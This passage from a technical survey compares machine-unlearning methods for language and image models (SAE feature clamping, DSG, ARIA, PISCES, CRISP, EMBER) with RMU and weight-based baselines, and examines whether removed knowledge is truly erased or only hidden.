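Suppressing random directions in gemma-2-2b-it caused much less forgetting and added more loss than suppressing the real feature directions. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the real ones. This suggests that the method disrupts gemma-2b-it more generally. Farrell and colleagues compare this effect with RMU, which other researchers had found to work partly by detecting harmful prompts and adding a large vector. Projecting out a single direction restored much of the knowledge in RMU-trained models.

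The result for gemma-2-2b-it rules out only the simplest kind of disruption. A particular direction may matter because a negative clamp adds false information, as in the triangle, and not because the knowledge was stored there. The two tests also used different layers, SAEs and ways of choosing features, so the contrast may have little to do with the models.

### Faults of learned dictionaries

Clamping may work imperfectly partly because the learned features don't match the network's own. In feature splitting, several learned features divide up what the network represents as one. Shi and colleagues report that at least ten learned features in GPT-2 small together represented a single two-valued attribute, a position in a sentence, and fired on mostly separate sets of prompts. Clamping only nine of the ten leaves some of those prompts unaffected.

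The training objective can cause splitting by itself. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data made of two clusters in 100 dimensions, for which a dictionary should need only two entries. A dictionary with 1,000 random entries had a lower combined penalty than the best two-entry dictionary.

*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to train an SAE for an image generator, so that each concept, such as bears, gets one feature instead of being split across several. This reduced the search for good settings by 97% compared with an unlabelled SAE, and improved the score for removing objects by 9%. The editor has to know the concepts in advance, which is easier for objects such as bears than for all the knowledge relevant to a bioweapon.

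Feature absorption occurs when a general feature stops firing on some inputs it applies to because a more specific feature already represents it there. Suppose a network represents biology along w₁ and viruses along a perpendicular direction w₂, and that every text about viruses is also about biology. The obvious dictionary has one entry for each direction, and both fire on virus texts. An alternative dictionary detects biology along w₁ − w₂ and reconstructs virus texts with a single entry, w₁ + w₂.

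| Text | Activations | Obvious dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other biology | w₁ | Biology fires | Biology fires |
| Viruses | w₁ + w₂ | Biology and viruses fire | Only viruses fires |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every text exactly, but the second has less total activity, so it scores better on the training objective. An editor who clamps the second dictionary's biology feature will miss every text about viruses. The two directions are perpendicular, so this failure can occur without superposition.

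*A is for Absorption* (2024) documented the problem using a spelling task. In Gemma 2 2B, one learned feature detects words that start with S but does not activate on the word "short". A feature specific to that word carries the information instead. Setting this second feature to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 on the logarithmic scale of its outputs, while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. In the SAEs tested, average absorption rates reached about 35% and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

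Dictionaries also leave part of the activations unexplained. For Claude 3 Sonnet, three SAEs with up to 34 million features each explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer, so as much as a third may be missing. Shi and colleagues also cite a formula fitted to SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share is

0.186 + 2.708 / n^0.317,

where n is the number of learned features. This gives 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. It never falls below 18.6%, although that limit is an extrapolation. The residue isn't just noise, because a linear function of the activations can predict part of it, and larger dictionaries struggle with much the same contexts as smaller ones.

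### Do better dictionaries remove knowledge better?

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and gave each an unlearning score based on the method of Farrell and colleagues. They tried 16 combinations of settings per SAE and chose the one with the lowest accuracy on WMDP biology among those that kept at least 99% accuracy on history, geography, computer science and human ageing. They therefore checked for damage only in subjects unrelated to most of the biology they were trying to remove.

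The SAEs that reconstruct activations best are not clearly the best for unlearning. The original ReLU design was the worst at reconstruction but about as good as the newer ones at unlearning. Wider dictionaries reconstructed better but showed more feature absorption in nearly every design. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) similarly found that extra training improved how well one type of SAE separated concepts on two tests but lowered its unlearning score.

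The choice of layer mattered more. Earlier layers worked best, and SAEs from late layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B scored close to zero at every width. This may be because the model has already moved the relevant information to the last token by a late layer, as Karvonen and colleagues observed in the spelling task.

Small differences in the unlearning score may mean little. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited the other SAEBench scores and found some noisy, but did not audit the unlearning score because it requires chat models.

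### Deciding from the whole input

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, kept an existing dictionary and changed the rule for when to clamp. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), has four steps:

1. For each learned feature, divide its average squared activation on the forget set by the same average on the retain set. Among the features with the highest ratios, select those most active on the forget set, typically 10 to 20.
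2. For each input, calculate the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires.
3. Set a threshold that 95% of retain texts stay below.
4. If an input exceeds the threshold, clamp all the selected features on every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

One stray activation in a history question no longer triggers the clamp, because a single token is too small a share of the input. DSG's ratio in the first step is closely related to the one in SSD, but it compares forget and retain scores for learned features instead of single weights. The two ratios are related because, as Muhamed and colleagues show under simple assumptions, a feature's average squared activation is proportional to the Fisher information of its decoder weights.

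They compared both methods on the 522 WMDP biology questions that gemma-2-2b-it answers correctly in every order of the answer choices, so the original model scores 100%. For each method, the table shows the setting that lowered this score the most while keeping at least 99% accuracy on four unrelated subjects.

| Method | What it changes | WMDP biology | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Single weights | 99.4% | 99.7% |
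| Clamping by token | Learned features | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | Weights in three layers | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| DSG | Learned features | 29.6% | 99.3% |

SSD removed almost nothing within the limit on damage, while clamping removed a great deal even with the simpler rule. This is one of the few direct comparisons of parameter editing and feature suppression, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the dictionary, because SSD shrinks weights permanently, whereas clamping pushes activations far outside their usual range and can leave most inputs unaffected. Gradient ascent did no better than SSD, so the poor result isn't specific to scoring single weights.

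Further tests examined the two changes in DSG separately. With the old clamping rule, the new way of choosing features lowered WMDP accuracy by an average of 8% at the same clamp strength. Strong clamps still reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects under that rule, but adding the threshold kept it above 99%.

The four unrelated subjects are the same ones that SAEBench uses, so they can't show whether DSG blocks harmless questions about virology or medicine, where the selected features would fire often. A second, more demanding benchmark uses the Harry Potter books as its forget set and a fan encyclopedia about them as its retain set. DSG reduced the score for knowledge of the books from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score on the encyclopedia rose from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU barely changed either score. The gate can evidently separate closely related material in some cases, though two sources that differ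 in style may be easier to tell apart than two neighbouring sciences.

### Using the dictionary only as a detector

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) replaces clamping with a small linear classifier, trained on the SAE's activations to recognise text related to the forget set. The classifier in this method, called ARIA, uses how often each learned feature has fired, its highest activation so far, and its highest activation in the first 64 tokens. When the classifier's score passes a threshold, the model answers "I don't know". Otherwise, the model runs unchanged.

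This avoids both the overlap of decoder directions and the reconstruction error, so false firing and missed detections are the only costs left. If the replacement answer never leaks anything, then

average leakage ≤ (share of forget inputs missed) × (largest possible leakage), and

average damage ≤ (share of retain inputs flagged) × (largest possible damage).

These limits hold only for inputs like those used to measure the two shares. The rate of false alarms could be much higher on a closely related subject.

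On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, ARIA reduced the accuracy of two small models from about 32% to 0%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing because the models answered "I don't know", which is never one of the options. Both models started only slightly above chance, so the test could show little loss of knowledge. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 points in one model and 1.4 in the other. Both score only about 36% on MMLU, so if the flagged questions were no easier or harder than the rest, ARIA blocked about 1.4% and 3.8% of all MMLU questions. That could be one or two whole subjects out of MMLU's 57.

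Some of the false alarms had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Li, Duan and colleagues traced several to learned features for a style of answering, including one that activates on openings such as "The correct answer is". The forget set contained many such phrases, so the classifier associated them with forbidden knowledge.

On questions about invented authors, a statistical test compared the model with one never trained on those authors. A p-value near 100% means the two are hard to tell apart. ARIA's p-value was 0.01%, lower than those of all four weight-based methods (1.4% to 3.7%), because a model that refuses to answer behaves differently from one that never learned the answers.

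Experiments on image generators provide stronger evidence for using features to detect a concept without clamping them. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026), Shi and colleagues examined published methods that multiply a concept's learned features by a negative number. A typical multiplier pushed between 45% and 100% of the edited activations outside their normal range of lengths, depending on the SAE. Between 43% and 61% of the images had visible faults, compared with 1% to 2% before the edit. Weaker multipliers left some of the concept in place. When the researchers used the features only to find the affected image patches, then replaced those patches, the share of faulty images fell from 57% to 16% for one method. The features had located the concept well enough, and most of the damage came from multiplying them.

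The dictionary may not be needed if it serves only as a detector. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison on 500 named concepts in which simple directions trained on labelled examples detected them better than SAE features did. An SAE is more useful for showing why a detector fired, as with the answer openings, and for suggesting concepts nobody thought to label.

### The weights stay the same

None of these edits changes the language model itself. Farrell and colleagues say the original knowledge is still in the weights, and Cassano and colleagues point out that detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly. This is suppression by the definitions used here, however low the test scores fall. It can still be useful if people reach the model only through an API, because the provider controls whether the SAE runs, but it offers no protection once someone has a copy of the weights.

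Learned features can also guide a permanent change to a model's weights. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models not to activate features linked to a recurring error.

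## Writing feature edits into the weights

Unlike clamping, several newer methods change the model's weights. They use an SAE only to decide what to change, and the model then runs without it.

The most direct way to write a feature edit into the weights is to project the feature's direction out of a weight matrix that reads it. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) does this in a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The goal was to repair the model's response to neutral particles below an energy threshold. One SAE feature fired on 99% of such particles in one dataset and on only 0.8% of real neutral particles in another. Removing the matching direction from three attention heads changed 1,533 parameters and left accuracy on ordinary jets the same. Editing fewer heads, or removing only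 half of each direction, preserved more of the model's response to real physics but repaired less.

That feature was almost perfectly specific to an unusually narrow target. Knowledge of a subject involves many features, and many neurons write each of them.

### PISCES

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced a method called PISCES that edits what neurons write. The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons,

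MLP(x) = Σ aᵢvᵢ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the vector of its output weights. Because the output is a weighted sum of these vectors, an SAE trained on the layer's outputs can also decompose the vectors themselves. PISCES has five steps:

1. Choose a few words that stand for the concept, such as "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" for the culture of Greece. Add their variants and other tokens with similar embeddings.
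2. Multiply each learned feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which shows the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. Keep features for which more than four of these are concept tokens. Then discard by hand any that mix in other subjects, such as one that promotes "Greece" along with "Italians" and "Egyptians", and any whose removal clearly lowers MMLU accuracy.
3. Run every neuron's output vector through the SAE. If m is the highest score that any neuron gets for a feature, select the neurons that score at least τm, where τ is between 0 and 1.
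4. In each selected vector, set the feature to −μm, where μ controls the strength of the edit. (Some neurons have negative activations when the concept comes up, and for these PISCES reverses the sign.)
5. Convert the result back into a vector with the SAE's decoder, and put it in place of the neuron's old output weights.

PISCES edits only the strongly matching vectors because SAEs reconstruct them imperfectly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that rebuilding too many of Gemma 2 2B's about 240,000 MLP neurons introduces errors that can harm knowledge of similar topics and make the model's text less coherent.

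Superposition gives another reason to edit only a few neurons. When many features share a space, almost every neuron's vector overlaps slightly with the concept's direction by chance. Removing that direction from all of them would amount to the orthogonal projection described earlier, which weakens every overlapping feature on every input. An edit to a few neurons takes effect only when those neurons are active.

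Suppose a polysemantic neuron has the output vector 0.6g + 0.8c, where g and c are perpendicular features for golf and chess. Zeroing the neuron would remove both. Setting only the golf feature to zero leaves 0.8c, so in this example the change of basis lets us remove golf without changing the chess component.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried values of μ from 4 to 50 in PISCES, all of which go further than deleting the feature. With μ at 10 and m at 0.6, the new vector is −6g + 0.8c, so the neuron now writes a strong negative golf signal even when it fires on text about chess. Strong negative values also magnify the interference from overlap. For any third feature that overlaps with golf by 0.1, the reading shifts by −0.66 for each unit of the neuron's activation, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.6 the neuron originally contributed to golf.

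*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares two authors with the PISCES paper, uses PISCES as its main example of concept erasure. In the survey's simplified illustration, the edited layer's outputs no longer contain the removed features. But if the edit sets the features to negative values, the outputs still contain them, with the opposite sign.

### Results for eleven concepts

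Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, uranium and guns, one at a time from two chat models. For each concept, they wrote 50 open-ended test questions, along with questions on similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. They compared PISCES with four other methods and tried 100 settings of each. ELM trains a low-rank adapter to change the model's output probabilities for text about the concept. MEMIT and AlphaEdit overwrite individual facts. In the relearning test, they trained the edited model on text about the concept with the answers to the test questions removed.

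All figures are percentages of the unedited model's score.

| Method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2b-it** | | | | |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| **Llama-3.1-8b-it** | | | | |
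| PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |

In Gemma, PISCES had the best score in every column. Its lead over RMU on MMLU is clear, but the error bars overlap on the concept and on similar topics. In Llama, PISCES and RMU were practically tied before the relearning test. After it, the RMU model had recovered nearly all of what it had lost, and the PISCES model about two thirds.

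A low score after relearning can also result from general damage to the model. MEMIT did as well as PISCES on this test in Gemma, but it also cut the model's MMLU performance by almost half. PISCES did little such damage, so damage is less likely to explain its low score.

Some of the wrong answers suggest that PISCES redirects questions to a neighbouring subject. When asked which area of a golf course contains the cup, the edited Gemma answered that balls on a pool table go into the pocket. When asked for Ireland's best-selling rock band, it named the Beatles as the best-selling band in the UK. A strong negative value could cause this by adding false information, as clamping did in the triangle.

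PISCES also depends on whether the SAE has suitable features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged whether each selected feature matched its concept or only a broader or different one. Concepts with better-matched features tended to have lower accuracy after the edit (a correlation of −0.72 over the eleven concepts). Gemma kept 37% of its original accuracy on uranium, where all seven features were about nuclear matters in general, and 4% on golf, where all nine features matched.

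The correlation disappears without uranium and pornography, the only two concepts with no matching features. For ancient Rome, only half of the features matched, but Gemma kept just 3% of its accuracy. Matching features don't guarantee lasting removal, since Gemma's score on golf returned to 77% after relearning.

Editing more features tended to do more damage. The number of selected features had a correlation of −0.64 with MMLU performance, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute to accumulated reconstruction errors. Removing the concept of guns required editing 17 features, the most of any concept, and reduced Gemma's scores to 85% of their original value on MMLU and 65% on similar topics. Interference between overlapping features would produce the same pattern, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

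### Training the weights to stop activating features

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) chooses features by when they fire instead of by the words they promote. For each feature, it counts the tokens on which the feature fires in the target text and in the retain text. It takes the features with the largest difference between the two counts, then keeps those whose total activation on the target text is at least three times that on the retain text.

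CRISP then trains a low-rank adapter in the model's early layers. The loss has three parts:

- the average activation of the chosen features on the target text
- the squared change in the model's activations on the retain text
- the squared change in its final-layer activations on 20 harmless sentences about the subject, to keep its writing coherent.

The second part is the same as the retain penalty in RMU. On target text, RMU pushes the whole activation towards a random direction, whereas CRISP mainly lowers the activations of the chosen features. CRISP also penalises the average activation of all features, which affects features it hasn't selected.

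CRISP uses features to define a training goal and gradient descent to find weights that achieve it, whereas PISCES determines which weights to change. Training can reach this goal without removing the knowledge, because the loss is low whenever the chosen features are inactive. The same information might still be present along directions the SAE doesn't detect.

Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on WMDP, with general biology papers as the retain text for biosecurity. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for the last column, which shows another language model's ratings, from 0 to 2, of the fluency of the model's writing about biology.

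| | WMDP-Bio | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | | |
| Original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |
| RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
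| ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 |

CRISP brought WMDP accuracy close to chance and lowered the models' scores on ordinary biology exams by only one to three points, compared with six to nine for RMU. These exams are a harder test of collateral damage than the history and geography questions used for many clamping methods. However, the retain text protected general biology, the same subject they test. Ashuach and colleagues didn't report separate results for virology, which is closer to the knowledge being removed.

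The exam scores also don't reflect all of the damage. Llama's fluency fell by more than a third on a set of prompts that included harmless openings about antibiotics and cancer cells.

CRISP's advantage was smaller for other targets. On the cybersecurity questions, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.0% to 29.4%, compared with 33.7% for RMU, but it also reduced the model's MMLU score by 2.3 points, while RMU didn't reduce it at all. In Gemma, the unedited model had a higher combined score for forgetting, retention and writing quality than the models edited with any of the three methods. For knowledge of Harry Potter, CRISP had a better combined score than RMU in Gemma but a worse one in Llama.

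Some of the features that CRISP suppressed fired on text that did not match their labels. One feature in Gemma, which an automatic tool labelled as being about flowers, also fired on text about viral genome replication. Another, labelled as financial crises, fired on reports of poisonings and terrorist attacks. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have merged several concepts into one feature, or that the labels may be incomplete. If the features are mixed, suppressing them could affect text about flowers or finance, which the biology exams would not detect.

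*PEAK* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators. It trains the generator's weights to suppress features that respond to a concept, with a penalty for changing other features. A large penalty can weaken the removal by restricting the changes too much, and the best setting was only 0.02. Training only the cross-attention weights, which connect the text prompt to the image, gave the best balance between removal and image quality.

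### A later comparison of PISCES, CRISP and RMU

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested PISCES, CRISP and RMU under the same protocol, with up to 18 concepts. Two of the three researchers also worked on PISCES. In these tests, CRISP's advantage over RMU largely disappeared. On multiple-choice questions, the unedited Gemma scored 73.3% on the concepts and 89.2% on similar topics.

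| | Concept, Gemma | Similar topics, Gemma | Concept, Llama | Similar topics, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% | 36.9% | 76.6% |
| RMU | 43.4% | 72.4% | 22.8% | 78.0% |

CRISP removed more of the target knowledge from Gemma than RMU did, but damaged knowledge of similar topics slightly more. In Llama, RMU removed more and did less damage. The damage was worse when the models had to write their own answers. On such questions, Gemma's accuracy on similar topics fell from 81.9% to 41.9% after CRISP and to 46.0% after RMU. For eight of the concepts, PISCES, CRISP and RMU all reduced accuracy on written-answer questions about the concept to between 2.5% and 8.2% in both models.

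The retain text may explain why CRISP damaged neighbouring knowledge so much more here than in its original tests. Suslik and colleagues used general Wikipedia sentences, whereas Ashuach and colleagues used text from the same field. If this explanation is right, CRISP originally did little damage to ordinary biology partly because the model was trained on ordinary biology, and not only because of the choice of features.

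Suslik and colleagues also found that some damage occurs because most of these methods edit only the MLP layers, while a model also stores knowledge in the token embeddings at its input. This damage has little to do with overlapping features. Their method, EMBER, writes the embeddings as sums of shared directions, with each direction used by only a few tokens. It then subtracts the directions that belong to the concept. Unlike PISCES, it leaves the reconstruction error in place, so the rest of each embedding doesn't change.

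EMBER edits the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept. On its own, it reduced Gemma's accuracy on the concepts from 73.3% to 49.4%, and on similar topics only from 89.2% to 86.4%. Replacing the same embeddings with an average embedding reduced accuracy on the concepts only to 62.8%, so the choice of directions mattered. When Suslik and colleagues added EMBER to CRISP, accuracy on similar topics rose from 70.9% to 82.0%, and accuracy on the concepts fell further, to 29.2%.

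The EMBER paper suggests that methods which ignore the embeddings have to edit the MLP layers more aggressively to compensate. If so, some of the collateral damage that seems to result from superposition comes from editing too few parts of the model. EMBER also made relearning harder. In Llama, a version that edited both the embeddings and the MLP layers limited accuracy after relearning to 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods.

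EMBER probably works best for concepts with their own vocabulary. A word like "Hogwarts" has little use outside Harry Potter, while dangerous biology shares most of its words with ordinary biology.

### Neurons and features as units

Neither PISCES nor CRISP tests whether features are better units than neurons, because each was compared with methods that differ from it in many other ways. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared features and neurons directly in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used facts the models had already learned, such as that Heaton Park is in Manchester. For each fact, they switched off either the most active SAE features or the "knowledge neurons" that an existing localization method had identified.

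| | Features, 2B | Neurons, 2B | Features, 9B | Neurons, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of the right answer | 85% | 45% | 84% | 43% |
| Interpretability score | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

To score interpretability, another language model described what a feature or neuron responds to and predicted its activation on new examples. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Switching off a single feature lowered the probability of the answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as switching off a single neuron.

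The first row may exaggerate the difference. Chen and colleagues set neurons to zero directly, but to switch off a feature, they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Farrell and colleagues found that this replacement can harm predictions by itself.

Chen and colleagues then tested removing facts permanently. They trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, with six wordings of each question. The neuron-based method removed a fact by zeroing all the output weights of its knowledge neurons. Their feature-based method, FeatureErase, zeroes selected weights of the neurons whose contribution to the relevant features exceeds a threshold.

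| | Features, 2B | Neurons, 2B | Features, 9B | Neurons, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed facts the model fails to give | 81% | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| The same, with reworded questions | 77% | 25% | 67% | 20% |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly | 60% | 19% | 65% | 20% |

FeatureErase did better on every measure, especially with reworded questions, where neuron removal mostly failed. It also changed perplexity only about a third as much. But these results can't show how much of the benefit comes from the features. FeatureErase zeroes some of a neuron's output weights, while neuron removal zeroes all of them. Chen and colleagues don't report a control that zeroes the same number of weights chosen another way.

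FeatureErase also still zeroes single weights. It uses the SAE to help select them but edits them in the original basis, so it can't remove one feature from a polysemantic neuron as cleanly as setting the golf feature to zero did. It's also unclear how FeatureErase selects weights, because a feature's pattern has only one number per neuron, which gives no reason to prefer some of that neuron's output weights over others. Chen and colleagues call their way of translating features into weights suboptimal.

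### Comparing feature edits with curvature-based edits

These studies give some evidence that features work better than neurons, and mixed evidence that feature-guided edits work better than RMU. They don't show whether features are better than curvature for choosing an edit, because none of their baselines selects weights by curvature. The closest baselines, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, use the covariance of a layer's inputs, which is also one of the two matrices in K-FAC. But they use it to limit side effects while they overwrite listed facts in preset layers. This method is poorly suited to removing a whole concept such as uranium, because an editor would have to list every fact the model knows about it.

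No published study appears to compare SAE-guided weight edits with curvature-based ones on the same model and target. The closest is a test by Muhamed and colleagues, in which clamping removed far more biology knowledge than SSD. But the test used only scores for individual weights, and the clamps were not written into the weights.

The two literatures also differ in most other respects.

| | Feature-guided weight edits | Curvature-based edits |
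|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B | Image classifiers, Zephyr-7B, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Targets | Named concepts, WMDP, invented private facts | Image classes, WMDP, invented authors, memorised passages |
| Tests of damage | Similar topics, biology exams, MMLU, fluency | Other image classes, MMLU, perplexity, changes in predictions on everyday instructions |

K-FADE and CRISP each did less collateral damage than RMU, which appears in both literatures. But these comparisons used different models and different measures, so they don't show which method improved on RMU more.

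Even the results for RMU vary widely between studies. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU reduced accuracy by 48% on WMDP and 28% on nearby subjects. Ashuach and colleagues found reductions of 49% on WMDP-Bio but only 12% on nearby subjects. The two studies chose different nearby subjects and may have used different RMU settings. CRISP reduced accuracy on the biology exams by 3.5%, so the difference between RMU and CRISP is only about half the difference between the two RMU estimates for nearby subjects.

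An edit can also combine features and curvature, because they serve different purposes. CRISP uses features to define what the edit should achieve, while K-FADE uses the curvature of the retain set to determine how far to move the weights in each direction. An editor could divide the gradient of CRISP's loss by K-FADE's curvature estimates. Comparing the result with each method alone, on the same model and with the same retain text, would show whether features still help once curvature has corrected the basis of the weights.

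## Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

An edit with few side effects may have removed a feature cleanly, or it may have left the feature in place and only stopped it from affecting the output. Superposition is a reason to suspect the second, because deleting a feature that overlaps with others in a layer usually disturbs them. An edit with no side effects may therefore not have changed the layer.

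### Silencing one output of an autoencoder

Samanta and colleagues tested this in small autoencoders with known features. Each of an input's 16 features is present with 10% probability, and the encoder compresses them into four hidden numbers. The decoder computes each output by applying ReLU to a weighted sum of the hidden numbers plus a bias. The encoder stays fixed during training and represents two of the features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions.

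They compared edits that remove B from the hidden layer with one that trains B's output to stay near zero by adding the square of that output to the loss. They measured how well the output still detects B using the AUROC, the probability that the output is higher on a random input with B than on a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows averages over 30 autoencoders.

| Edit | Detection of B (AUROC) | Squared error on A |
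|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train B's output to stay silent | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

All three edits stop the model from outputting B. Deleting B's direction more than doubles the error on A, while silencing B's output leaves that error unchanged. Each output has its own weights, so training B's output can't affect A's. It can't change the hidden layer either, so that layer still contains B.

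To recover B, the researchers reset a single number, the bias of B's output, to a value saved before the suppression. In 100 autoencoders with opposite features, this raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, though it often got B's strength wrong.

Suppose B at strength 0.8 adds 0.8 to the sum for B's output, A at the same strength subtracts 0.8, and the suppression lowers the bias from 0 to −1. The sum is then −0.2 when only B is active and −1.8 when only A is active, and ReLU turns both into zero. Restoring the bias to 0 makes the output 0.8 for B and leaves it at zero for A.

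A higher output alone doesn't prove recovery. If we replace ReLU with the absolute value in this example, the output is 0.2 for B and 1.8 for A, the wrong feature. In the experiment, this change lowered the AUROC to 0.159. A recovery test therefore needs to include inputs that don't contain the target.

Restoring the bias worked less well in other networks. In networks that had learned their own encoders, it raised the AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression. It made almost no difference in networks with an extra trainable layer before the output. In networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output by 95%, but the AUROC stayed at 0.85 without any repair, so B's output could still be used to tell which inputs contained B.

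### When the encoder can also change

Most unlearning methods also change the weights that form a model's representations. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder during suppression, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer helped (AUROC 0.501). The score of a linear probe, a classifier trained to detect B from the hidden numbers, fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

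By these tests, B was gone, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees still detected a weak trace of it, scoring 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. The trace was fragile, since this probe also fell to chance when the researchers added noise a tenth as large as the original activations.

To find the cause, they started from autoencoders with a silenced output and trained only the other 15 outputs, which shrank B's direction to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in all the training inputs, its direction kept its full length. Training only B's own output shortened it only to 0.176. So most of the removal came from training the outputs the model was supposed to keep.

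In these data, B is independent of the other features, so its contribution to the hidden layer acts as noise in their outputs. If v is that contribution for B at strength 1, it adds

(σ²/n)·vᵀHv

to the average error of the other outputs, where σ² is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of features, and H measures how strongly those outputs respond to each hidden direction. Training can lower the error by shrinking v in every direction to which they respond. This derivation assumes that the rest of the network stays fixed.

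Superposition helps removal here, because removing B reduces interference with the retained features. This may not apply to closely related knowledge. Samanta and colleagues point out that if B is correlated with the retained features, training can reward the network for keeping part of B. For example, facts about a dangerous virus help predict ordinary text about virology, so training on a retain set may preserve some of them.

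### Clauses that can be read from the weights

A probe that finds nothing may just be too weak. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* by using two-layer networks whose knowledge a person can read directly from the weights. They trained the networks on logical formulas, for example one with four clauses of four variables each. The network has to decide whether all the variables in at least one clause are true. After training, some neurons have large positive weights from the variables of one or more clauses. Other neurons keep the network from answering "true" when no clause is satisfied.

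Each clause stands for a piece of knowledge. The researchers removed clauses with gradient ascent and two other methods:

- Task-vector removal trains a copy of the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
- Distillation trains a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate the original on data without the target clause.

They chose settings that stopped the network from recognising the target but preserved the other clauses. They then trained each edited network for up to 60 rounds on the other clauses only. They counted the target as recovered if the network again recognised at least 80% of the inputs that satisfy it. The table gives the cosine distance between the old and new weights, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

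| Method | Distance from original weights | Target recovered, no shared variables | Target recovered, shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | At most 0.002 | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | At most 0.017 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | About 1 | 0% | 6% |

After gradient ascent and task-vector removal, the target clause was still visible in the weights, and training that never used it often brought it back. The distilled networks resisted this recovery. They were at a distance of about 1 from the original network, but a new network with different random starting weights would probably be just as far away even if it had learned every clause, so the distance is not in itself evidence of removal.

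The distilled networks could still learn the target clause from examples of it alone, but they took a median of 17 rounds, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after task-vector removal. When Kodama and colleagues trained them on all the clauses together, including the target, none reached 80% within 60 rounds. Some of their resistance may therefore come from difficulty learning any new clause.

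### Neurons that suppress answers

Language models are much harder to interpret, but they show signs of the same problem. If one neuron adds 3 to the score of an answer and unlearning makes another neuron subtract 3, the answer disappears although the first neuron hasn't changed. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Llama 3.2 3B after unlearning facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. With most unlearning methods, the negative contributions grew more than the positive ones shrank.

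They also converted the activations of intermediate layers into predictions. After gradient ascent with retain training, the predictions from some of the later layers ranked the correct answer above a random wrong one only about 20% of the time. A model without the knowledge would do so about half the time. Reversing these rankings would pick the correct answer about 80% of the time, so the information was still there.

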